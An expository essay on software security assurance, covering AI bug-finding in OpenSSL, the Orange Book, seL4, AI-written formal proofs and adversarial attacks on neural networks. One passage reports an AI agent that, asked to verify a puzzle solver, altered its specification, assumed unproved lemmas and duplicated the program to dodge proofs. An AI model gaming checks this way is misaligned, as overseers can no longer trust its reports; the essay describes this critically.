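AI has made the search for bugs much easier. AISLE, a company that sells automated bug-finding, began to examine OpenSSL in August 2025. Its system found all 12 vulnerabilities that the project fixed in January 2026 and five of the seven fixed in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some of the January vulnerabilities dated back to 1998. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, OpenSSL accepted AISLE's own fixes for half of the company's discoveries. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview has also found programming errors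 in several major cryptographic libraries.

One of the April flaws was in OpenSSL's code for AES, though it did not weaken the cipher. On certain processors, the program could read up to 15 bytes beyond the data it was supposed to process. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates the flaw as low in severity.

The pace has continued. OffSeq's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* counts 18 flaws in the June release. Kovacs (2026), in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*, reports about a dozen in September and as many in wolfSSL, a rival library. The 16 reported in Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) bring the total for these five releases to about 65, whereas OpenSSL averaged 14 a year from 2010 to 2020. Many of the new flaws are minor, but The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That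 Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) describes one from September that resembled Heartbleed. Nobody had reported attacks using it.

Whether cheap bug-finding helps defenders depends on how far it goes, as a model from Anderson's 2001 paper shows. Imagine a product with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, an attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and will find about one bug. Brian, the defender, can test for 10 million hours and will find about 10,000. That is only 1 percent of the total, so Brian has probably missed Paddy's. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 percent, ten times what the assumptions imply, but the conclusion is the same.)

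Now suppose AI multiplies the testing that both can do in a year. The chance that Brian misses any particular bug after T hours of testing is e^(−T/1,000,000,000).

| Testing by both sides | Bugs Paddy finds | Chance that Brian misses a given bug | Paddy's bugs that Brian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37% | 37 |
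| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Easier testing helps the attacker at first. It favours the defender only when the search for flaws becomes nearly exhaustive, and then the advantage is large. OpenSSL doesn't seem to have reached that point, because its releases in the second half of 2026 still fixed as many flaws as the January release.

The model also assumes that Brian repairs every bug immediately, that everyone installs the repair, and that nobody adds new bugs. None of this is true of OpenSSL. Anthropic reports that the people who check and repair bugs are struggling to keep up with the number that AI models find. Almost two months after the Heartbleed patch, 3 percent of popular encrypted sites had not installed it. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes.

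Anderson saw two better solutions. A single change could remove a whole class of bugs. For example, a language that checks every memory access would prevent errors like Heartbleed. Or designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough to find all the bugs in it. Engineers had understood the second idea since the early 1970s, but Anderson doubted that commercial vendors would adopt it, because it would make their platforms harder to program for.

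## The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel: an absolute standard for a whole system

In the early 1970s, the US military began trying to build computers whose security-critical code was small enough for experts to check completely. The Defense Department published a standard based on this aim in 1983. The standard's top class required mathematical proof. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s building a system for that class, then cancelled it after a successful field test.

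### Security as a theorem

Computer security became a problem when several people began to share one computer. The Air Force wanted users without security clearances to work on machines that also held classified files. Its testers broke into existing systems whenever they tried, even after expensive repairs. Roger Schell, the officer who led the Air Force's research, recalled people spending millions of dollars on security "to no real avail" (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

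A panel that Schell commissioned estimated in 1972 that the lack of a secure shared computer was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme around Schell's idea of a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that checks every request to read or change data. Mistakes elsewhere in the operating system would then not expose secrets. An early demonstration kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

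Schell also wanted an exact definition of security, so that evaluators could check a kernel against it instead of trying to imagine every attack. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation, a government research contractor, supplied one. Their model gives every user, program and file a classification level and has two main rules:

- No reading up: someone cleared for secret files cannot read top-secret ones.
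- No writing down: a program that is reading a secret file cannot write to an unclassified one.

The second rule stops a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly copying data to where a spy can read it. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every change it permits leads to another secure state.

Schell and his colleagues wanted systems that were proven impossible to penetrate. This was a higher standard than that of cryptographers, who accept a tiny probability that an attacker will guess the key.

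### What the model left out

Real systems needed exceptions to the rules. A program that manages a shared printer has to read top-secret documents and also add unclassified ones to the print queue, which the rule against writing down forbids. Designers had to exempt such programs and show that each one would never mix the two kinds of document. The exempt programs therefore became part of the trusted computing base, which grew well beyond the kernel.

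Information could also leak without breaking either rule, through what Lampson in 1973 called covert channels. Suppose a Trojan horse with top-secret access and a spy's program can both read the same unclassified file. The computer prevents anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. Every second, the Trojan horse signals a 1 by reading the file or a 0 by leaving it alone. The spy's program tries to change the file, and records a 1 if the attempt fails or a 0 if it succeeds.

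A channel that leaks one bit per second would take about three months to copy a one-megabyte document, but just over four minutes to leak a 256-bit AES key. Closing every such channel would have required giving up much of the sharing that made these computers efficient. The designers of one kernel for IBM machines settled for reducing the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described another gap in the model. He imagined a System Z that responds to any request by moving every user and file to the lowest classification. Nobody can then read up or write down, so McLean argued that the system satisfies Bell and LaPadula's theorem, even though everyone can read everything. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but it did show that a definition can be exact and still leave out something people need. Cryptographers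 face a milder version of this problem, since the coin-toss game for ciphers doesn't cover the timing leaks in AES software.

### The Orange Book and class A1

The Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in August 1983 and the definitive version in December 1985. It is known as the Orange Book because of the colour of its cover. Companies submitted products to a centre at the NSA, whose evaluators decided which Orange Book class each one met. The counts below come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) and include some products more than once because companies submitted new versions.

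| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may see their files | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter controls, such as clearing old data from reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, with rules on reading and writing | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

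A lower class, D, was for products with little or no protection.

For A1, developers had to write a formal security model and a formal top-level specification, which describes mathematically what the trusted parts of the system do. They then had to prove that the specification obeyed the model, using software that the NSA's centre had approved. They also had to analyse the specification for covert channels, and to control distribution so that nobody could alter the product on its way to the customer. The centre published its guide to trusted distribution in 1988.

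A1 did not require a proof that the program itself matched the specification. Early drafts had reserved that for a higher class, A2, but the authors dropped it because proving code was too slow. On one early project, a highly trained specialist verified between two and six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would need

50,000 / 6 ≈ 8,300 to 50,000 / 2 = 25,000 working days,

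or roughly 33 to 100 years of one person's work. Researchers later completed such a proof for seL4, a much smaller kernel.

Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called this compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof", because verifying a design proves nothing about a program that departs from it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, defended it. He argued that a proof of the code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its vendor would have released three or four more versions. Both sides were right, which makes it very hard to be certain about a system that keeps changing.

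### Digital's kernel

Digital conceived its kernel in 1981 for the VAX, its popular line of minicomputers. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes the kernel as a virtual-machine monitor, a program that lets several operating systems run on one computer as if each had the machine to itself. Digital could thus put a new, carefully checked layer under the large operating systems its customers already used.

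The team worked in a locked laboratory, on a machine inside a locked cage with no connection to the company's network, because one disloyal programmer could have planted a backdoor. A prototype was running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites began only in late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, far more than the early demonstration. The team never finished the formal top-level specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines. In a 1991 retrospective, the designers admitted that they had not kept the proofs and the code as closely linked as they wanted, but they were still confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

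Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the VAX security kernel in 1990 because, by his own account, he thought too few customers would buy it. Some colleagues believed there were enough buyers, but Honeywell's experience supports him. Its SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so the company did no more formal work.

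Some of Digital's difficulties were due to the circumstances of the time. US export rules made it hard to sell B3 and A1 operating systems even to close NATO allies. Customers were also moving from large shared computers to individual workstations, and the kernel was designed for shared computers. The Orange Book encouraged this mismatch because its classes applied to standalone computers, as Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* To save development time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the common way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained.

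The delay behind these problems is harder to avoid. NIST could choose AES for machines that nobody had designed yet, because a cipher's definition does not depend on the computer that runs it. A kernel controls particular hardware, and by 1989 the VAX model Digital had chosen was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Digital planned to catch up, but this required more development, and Lipner did not expect sales to repay the cost. A different team might have included Ethernet, but over eight years of work customers will usually come to want something the original design lacks.

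Having few buyers raised the cost per sale. The $127 million that AES cost NIST would come to more than $4 million each if it were spread over 30 sales instead of a billion devices. Evaluation alone could take years, so high-security products were expensive and out of date when they went on sale. Government agencies often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement so they could buy something cheaper and newer, which kept sales low and prices high.

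Developers also could not easily find more customers outside the military, because other buyers wanted a different kind of security. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records than about secrecy, and they had no system of clearances for the labels to enforce. Even some military users found the rules unsuitable. When the Naval Research Laboratory applied them to a message system, the system was almost unusable.

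Despite these problems, Blacker, a set of devices to protect the Defense Data Network, received an A1 rating in 1991, seven years after development began. It was meant for the military's own network, so it depended less on commercial sales. But its developers did not attempt formal proofs for its communications security, the part that used cryptography, because they considered such proofs beyond the state of the art.

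### Why required measures accumulate

Companies that aimed for the lower classes found that evaluators often read the Orange Book more strictly than the companies' own engineers, who had helped to write it. The book required only limited documentation for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents, which companies sometimes hired contractors to write after the product was finished. One contributor to the evaluators' online forum wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

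A company could hardly prove such a demand unnecessary. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why this is a general problem. A single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but we can't conclude that a system is secure because nobody has broken into it yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble. This doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because someone might guess his tomorrow.

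| Claim about a measure | What would refute it | Can anyone observe that? |
|---|---|---|
| It is enough to keep a system secure | A break-in despite the measure | Yes |
| A system without it is insecure | A system without it that will never suffer a break-in | No |
| It reduces break-ins under stated conditions | Equal losses with and without it under those conditions | Yes, with enough cases |

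Experience can therefore only add measures to the list, as people discover new attacks. The philosophical paper *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. This works for claims that a measure is enough, but nobody can produce a counterexample to a claim that a measure is necessary.

Claiming only that a measure "improves" security does not solve the problem. If users with the measure suffer as much harm as users without it, its supporters can say that it is a second line of defence that has not yet been needed, or that attackers have found an easier route for now. The attack may also be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year and the measure halves the risk, there would be an average of half a victim a year among a million users with the measure, compared with one among a million users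 without it.

Measures that make sense separately can become impossible together. Using a different random password for every account stops a thief who steals one from opening the others. But with 100 accounts and 40 bits of randomness in each password, the user has to remember

100 × 40 + log2(100!) ≈ 4,525 bits,

where the second term covers which password belongs to which account. This is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Experts can't easily say which rules to drop, because each rests on different assumptions about attackers. In the slides for a talk on the subject, Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, recalls that Schneier once supported a proposal to stop hiding passwords as people type them, and a week later said he had probably been wrong.

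Governments eventually dropped many of the Orange Book's demands. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced it in 1999 and at first required similar documentation. But independent researchers had begun to find flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. The participating countries concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit. In 2014, officials running the US scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. Officials had tested whether evaluation improves results, and they took three decades to act on the answer. Nobody had shown that the documents were unnecessary in Herley's strict sense, which is a stronger claim.

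### Does the argument apply to ciphers?

Nobody can observe that a cipher is secure either. To refute the claim that AES-128 needs all ten rounds, someone would have to show that no one will ever break a nine-round version. Aumasson's proposal to remove rounds faces this obstacle, as did NIST's plan to reduce the capacity of SHA-3.

Herley extends the point to mathematical proofs of security, which start from assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack can refute a hardness assumption, as happened with SIKE. But if cryptographers assume that an attacker can obtain 2^105 chosen messages, no observation will show that they were too cautious.

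But cryptographers can test part of the claim that a cipher needs its rounds. The seven-round attacks show that AES-128 needs at least eight of its ten rounds to provide its claimed security. Only the ninth and tenth are purely precautionary, and their share of the computation is easily measured at one fifth. Evaluators of an operating system had no such scale for comparing an additional design document with an additional access rule.

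The waste is also easier to bear in cryptography. Herley gives the example of Diffie-Hellman, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. If it turned out to be more elaborate than necessary, little would be lost, because most of the effort went into analysing and programming it in the first place. Extra rounds slow a cipher every time it runs, but usually very little. Unnecessary password rules, however, take up people's time for as long as they remain in force, and unnecessary evaluation rules delay every new version of a product.

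## seL4 and machine-written proofs: what it costs to verify software

The Orange Book never required a proof of the code itself, because specialists could verify only a few lines a day. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, after roughly 20 person-years of work. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had written proofs about programs from 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Claude's theorems establish much less about each program than the seL4 proof does, but they took far less human labour.

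### From specification to binary

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only what no other program can safely do. It divides up memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and checks their permissions. File systems and network code run outside it, so a flaw in one of them need not give an attacker control of the whole machine.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how the proof connects the security users want to the instructions the processor runs.

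| From | To | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | Abstract specification | A kernel that follows the specification protects each program's data and resources, if the permissions are set up properly |
| Abstract specification | Executable specification | The detailed design does only what the abstract specification allows |
| Executable specification | C code | The C code does only what the design allows |
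| C code | Binary | The compiled instructions do only what the C code allows |

The abstract specification is meant to cover everything a program can observe the kernel doing, including how it responds to errors, but not how the kernel does it. Suppose it allows a request for memory either to succeed or to return an error. The executable specification might add the order in which the kernel looks for free space, and the C code might add the data structure that records that space. Each level adds detail but no behaviour that the level above forbids. The researchers could therefore prove the security properties on the abstract specification, which was much easier than proving them on the code, and then extend them to the binary.

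There are three main security properties. Integrity means a program cannot change data without permission, and availability means it cannot take away another program's resources. Confidentiality means it cannot read another program's data or work it out from what the kernel does. Confidentiality needs extra care when a proof about the specification is extended to the code, because if the specification allows either of two results, code that chooses between them according to a secret still satisfies it.

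Many of the theorems have the simple form "if condition P holds before an operation, condition Q holds afterwards". *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about swapping two of the kernel's permission records. If both records are valid and the kernel has no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), then it still has none after the swap. An expert proved this in three steps. The whole project contains about 20,000 theorems and lemmas.

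Automated tools check that the binary matches the C code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. If a compiler bug turned "less than" into "less than or equal to", the tools would normally fail to match the two, and the developers would have to fix or work around the bug. The complete chain of proofs rules out buffer overflows and injected code anywhere in the kernel, as long as its assumptions hold.

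### What the proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues list several assumptions:

- The processor behaves as the mathematical model describes. The model omits caches and simplifies devices and the switch from one program to another.
- The machine has started up correctly. The proof does not cover the boot process or the kernel's own initialisation.
- Whoever builds a system on seL4 has set up its permissions properly. The builder can check this condition with the same proof software.
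- The proof software itself is sound.

The model also does not represent time. A program might learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, as attackers did with the S-box in AES software, and the confidentiality proof would still be valid.

Ordinary testing also depends on assumptions, and testers rarely write them down. Klein and colleagues give the example of a kernel that writes a wrong value into the tables that map memory. The mistake might not change which path the program takes, so tests that exercise every branch could miss it.

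A team of professional attackers tested the assumptions in practice on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer used seL4 to separate flight planning from a copy of Linux. The team received full control of the Linux part and still could not disrupt the critical parts, although it had broken into earlier versions of the test vehicles. This suggests that the gaps in the model were not easy to exploit, but as the researchers acknowledge, it does not prove that the system is secure.

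### Half a day per line

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the seL4 proof at 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Other counts differ because the project kept growing. The total is more than 100,000 lines in He et al. and over 600,000 in Klein et al., which includes later proofs and proofs about programs outside the kernel.

At 250 working days a year, 20 person-years is 5,000 days, and

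5,000 / 8,700 ≈ 0.57 days per line,

or fewer than two lines a day. This is no faster than the rate that had discouraged the Orange Book's authors. At the same speed, the VAX kernel's 50,000 statements would have taken about 115 person-years. seL4 was feasible largely because it was so small.

Klein and colleagues estimate that verification cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems, but less than full high-assurance certification, which provides no proof of the code. If a person-year costs $200,000, the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line, compared with about $90 per line for conventional engineering.

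The designers also planned to spread the cost over many users. They made seL4 general enough to run in different kinds of products without a new proof for each, and it has been used in spacecraft, aircraft and internet-connected devices. Over a million devices, $4 million comes to $4 each. A company that verified a program only for its own use would have to pay the whole cost itself.

### Why length is a poor guide to cost

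Every proof needs a specification, and two programs of similar length can need very different ones. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) collected 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust. The average task involved 496 lines of specification and only 50 of proof. Specifications averaged 32 lines for a memory allocator and 2,037 for a controller in Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. The controller's specification was longer because it had to describe how the whole system could change from one state to the next.

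The work also multiplies when parts of a program share data. The absence of dangling pointers is an invariant, a condition that every operation must preserve. A program with 50 operations and 20 invariants has

50 × 20 = 1,000

combinations to prove. Doubling both numbers gives 4,000. Many combinations will be trivial, but a new feature that needs a new invariant can still create work in code that nobody has touched.

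Changes to existing code are expensive for a similar reason. Spiwack (2026) explains in *Are we formal proofs yet?* that a small change to one data type can break many proofs, which experts then have to repair one by one. New hardware can also require new proofs. The seL4 team first verified the kernel for one generation of ARM processors, then had to extend the work to others. Digital had a worse version of this problem with its VAX kernel, which fell behind the company's own hardware before anyone had finished the kernel's specification.

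### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from fuzz tests to avoid writing most specifications from scratch. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library millions of random or altered inputs and watches for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries, and each test already contains a rough specification that the program should not crash on any input.

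EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the researchers turned this idea into a theorem:

1. They compiled each test, together with the library code it calls, into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple instruction set.
2. They stated that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code).
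3. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled instructions satisfied this statement.
4. The core of Rocq, an established proof assistant, checked every step.

A 64-megabyte file has 512 million bits, so there are about 2^512,000,000 possible inputs. A fuzzer that ran a billion tests a second for a century would try only about 2^61 of them. A proof can cover them all because it reasons about the program's instructions instead of running each input. For example, a program might read one byte as a length, n, and copy n bytes into a 256-byte buffer. One byte can't hold a number above 255, so the copy always fits, whatever the rest of the file contains. If the buffer had 200 bytes, the proof would fail at n = 201 and reveal the bug.

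Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also repaired some of the programs, and the proofs for those programs apply only to the repaired versions.

The finished proofs cover 239 test entry points and run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. No person could review that much text, but no one needs to because a program checks the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that language models suit this work because the checker rejects invalid proofs, however convincing they look, and the model can try again. People still need to review the theorem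 and the models of the processor and operating system.

The guarantee covers only the code that a particular test can reach, in a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover libraries loaded at runtime or faulty hardware. Claude failed to verify some programs, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications for others to try. The company has also published proofs for programs that needed no repair and invited outsiders to check them.

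Even with these limits, the result changes the contest between attackers and defenders. In Anderson's model, the defender gains the advantage only once the search for bugs is nearly exhaustive, and a no-crash proof is exhaustive for one class of bugs. An attacker who spends a thousand times as much looking for a memory error in the covered code will find none, unless the model or checker is wrong. Such a proof could have ruled out Heartbleed if the test had reached the Heartbeat code and the model had treated reading past the end of a message as an error.

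### Where machine-written proofs have failed

He and colleagues tested how far AI could automate the kind of proof that seL4 needs. Their system uses a small language model, trained on existing proofs, to suggest the next step. A proof assistant runs each suggestion, while other tools repair faulty steps and discard paths that lead to a false statement. The system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, where an earlier attempt had proved 88 out of 1,077. It also cut the time experts spent writing proofs by an average of 79.8 percent.

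Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, could not prove the three-step theorem about swapping permissions. They misused a command specific to this type of proof and cited lemmas that did not exist. Both models date from late 2025, and Claude's work on the open-source libraries suggests that such failures are weak evidence about the best models a year later.

Other researchers report large savings. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) guided Claude through a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about 96 hours. Experts had spent several months on a closely related 5,300-line proof, but Claude had their proof as a template. Yang and colleagues' best agent completed more than 80 percent of their tasks, averaging 7.2 minutes each. It also finished 33 proofs that the developers of one operating system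 had not yet completed.

In all of these studies, people had already decided what the machine should prove. When an AI agent can also edit the specification, it may make its task easier. Spiwack asked an agent to write and verify a small program for solving logic puzzles. It changed the specification, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Rocq accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so Spiwack had to watch for altered statements in more than 7,000 lines of proof. Yang and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they forbade their agents to change specifications or add unproved assumptions and used a separate program to catch violations.

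Spiwack finished the program faster than he could have written and proved it by hand, but thought he would have been quicker writing it without a proof. His first version of the main invariant, about 50 lines long, left out some conditions, so the agent spent a long time trying to prove a false statement. He estimates that generating the proofs cost about a hundred times as much as generating the program.

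Vaughan (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a larger experiment by Tobias Philipp, in which an AI agent under his supervision wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including cryptographic algorithms, TLS 1.3 and a program for reading certificates. Verification software confirmed 49,280 conditions. Supervising the agent took between a twentieth and a fortieth of the effort of verifying the code by hand. Several critical defects nevertheless went undetected, even though the proofs were correct. Because the software does much the same job as OpenSSL, the experiment is a more realistic warning than Spiwack's puzzle solver.

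### What cheap proofs leave expensive

Lampson thought perfect security would require an exact specification of every trusted component and a proof that each component met its specification. Machines have made these proofs much easier to produce. They also weaken Neumann's objection that systems change faster than anyone can verify them. Spiwack found that agents were good at repairing proofs after a change, which used to be among the most laborious parts of verified software.

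Specifications now account for more of the cost. Suppose a project like seL4 needs 15 person-years to write the proofs and five to write the specification and model the hardware. If machines reduce proof-writing by 79.8 percent, as in He and colleagues' trial, the total becomes

15 × 0.202 + 5 ≈ 8 person-years.

Even if proofs were free, the figure would still be five. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification and modelling are already the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus's employer sells help with both, but the experiments by Spiwack and Philipp support the argument.

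A no-crash specification takes little work to write because it is almost the same for every program, but it leaves out most of what users want. A certificate checker that accepted every certificate could still satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break implicit rules about how software should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to make those rules explicit before a proof can rule the bugs out.

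Sometimes a good document already does this. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. Python has no such document, and Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that in practice Python means whatever CPython, its main implementation, does. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions line by line into the proof language Lean and compare each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs. By November 2026, the agents had written 613,318 lines, covered 16 percent of the program, and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for flaws that could crash Python or corrupt memory. But a faithful copy includes the original's mistakes, so a person still has to decide which behaviour is wrong.

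Anthropic's researchers met the same difficulty when Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. Nobody could prove that the description matched Python itself, so the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known exceptions. This is strong evidence, but it means the proof still depends on testing.

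Modelling the environment also takes a lot of work, but researchers can share a good model of a processor and use it for every program that runs on it. RISC-V was convenient to start with, but most servers and laptops use other processors, and a proof about a RISC-V program does not carry over to a version compiled for x86, the family made by Intel and AMD. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model. Proofs may therefore stop being restricted to RISC-V fairly soon. Timing is a harder problem, because manufacturers rarely publish enough detail about caches and other internal parts for anyone to model them exactly.

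The parts of a system outside the program are even harder to specify. seL4 enforces whatever permissions a builder chooses, including bad ones, and Klein and colleagues accept that proof does not stop people from giving their passwords to an impostor. A bank could prove that its server follows a written policy, but it would still have to choose the policy and persuade its staff to follow it.

A proof about a program's source code may not protect the system that uses it, as the compression library liblzma shows. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports using AI agents to prove that 22 of the library's functions handle memory safely. The work took 1,595 sessions, more than 70 per function, and people approved every change to the specifications. It also exposed an error in how the library handled empty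 input. But the most serious known attack on liblzma did not rely on such errors. In 2024, someone who had spent years earning the maintainer's trust hid a backdoor in the files used to build the library. A proof about the original source code would not have applied to the altered library, and a proof that the compiled version never crashes might well have succeeded, because a backdoor can work without causing a crash.

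## Learned models and filters: why robustness falls short of a cipher's standard

Every proof about seL4 or the open-source libraries began with a statement of what the program should do. Nobody can write a complete statement of this kind for a neural network that recognises pictures or answers questions. Researchers have instead proved narrow facts about how a network responds to small changes in its input, and companies have put filters around their models and paid people to attack them.

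### Why a neural network is unlike a cipher

A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic. People design the layers, but a training program adjusts the numbers in them, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The largest version of Google's language model Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters set this way, whereas one short formula produces all 256 entries of the S-box in AES.

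Correct behaviour is just as hard to define. The coin-toss game defines success against a cipher for every possible input. The right label for a picture is whatever a sensible person would say, and nobody has written that down for every picture. Researchers therefore make narrower claims about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that can make a model read it as a speed limit. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a typical claim: a network will still read handwritten digits correctly if the attacker changes each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

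This claim is exact, but nobody can settle it by testing. A digit in the usual test set has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each can take at least 77 of the 256 shades without exceeding the limit. The attacker can therefore choose from at least

77^784 ≈ 10^1,479

versions of one picture. A cipher has too many inputs to test as well, but cryptographers can trace how a one-byte change spreads through its rounds. A trained network has much less regularity to analyse.

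A network also has nothing like a key length, which a designer can increase slightly to multiply the attacker's work. Building a more capable model doesn't help much. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in scores accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance.

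In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier thought machine learning security resembled cryptanalysis in the 1990s, but with far weaker mathematical foundations. He expected most attackers to ignore the model and break into the ordinary software around it, as they do with ciphers.

### Image classifiers and adaptive attacks

Almost nobody who proposed a defence for image classifiers in 2017 tested it against adaptive attacks, and although nearly everyone did by 2020, the defences were hardly better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them. One network's accuracy under attack fell from 50 percent to 0.16 percent, lower than without the new defence.

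The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. But no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, so a defence that survives a standard set of attacks may still fail against an attack designed for it.

By 2024, Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences. One paper at a major security conference that year reported over 60 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. This is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. With ten possible digits, no classifier can label identical squares correctly more than about 10 percent of the time. Carlini changed one line of the test code and accuracy dropped to zero. The defence's designers repaired it twice, and each time another one-line change broke it.

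Cryptographers also break most new designs, but AES and several of its rivals survived. In the talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini named two ideas that had held up for image classifiers. The first, adversarial training, adds correctly labelled images altered by an attack to the training examples. This makes a network harder to fool but gives no proof that it will resist attacks nobody has tried. The second is certified defences, which come with a proof.

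### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness means a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer on a particular input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to obtain such proofs for large networks with a method called randomized smoothing:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each.
2. Classify all the copies and take the most common answer.
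3. Calculate how far anyone could move the original picture before a different answer might win.

The certified distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. With p = 0.99, it is 1.16.

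R measures the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, so these distances are small. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 150,528 colour values. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 could change one of them by half its range, or all of them by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

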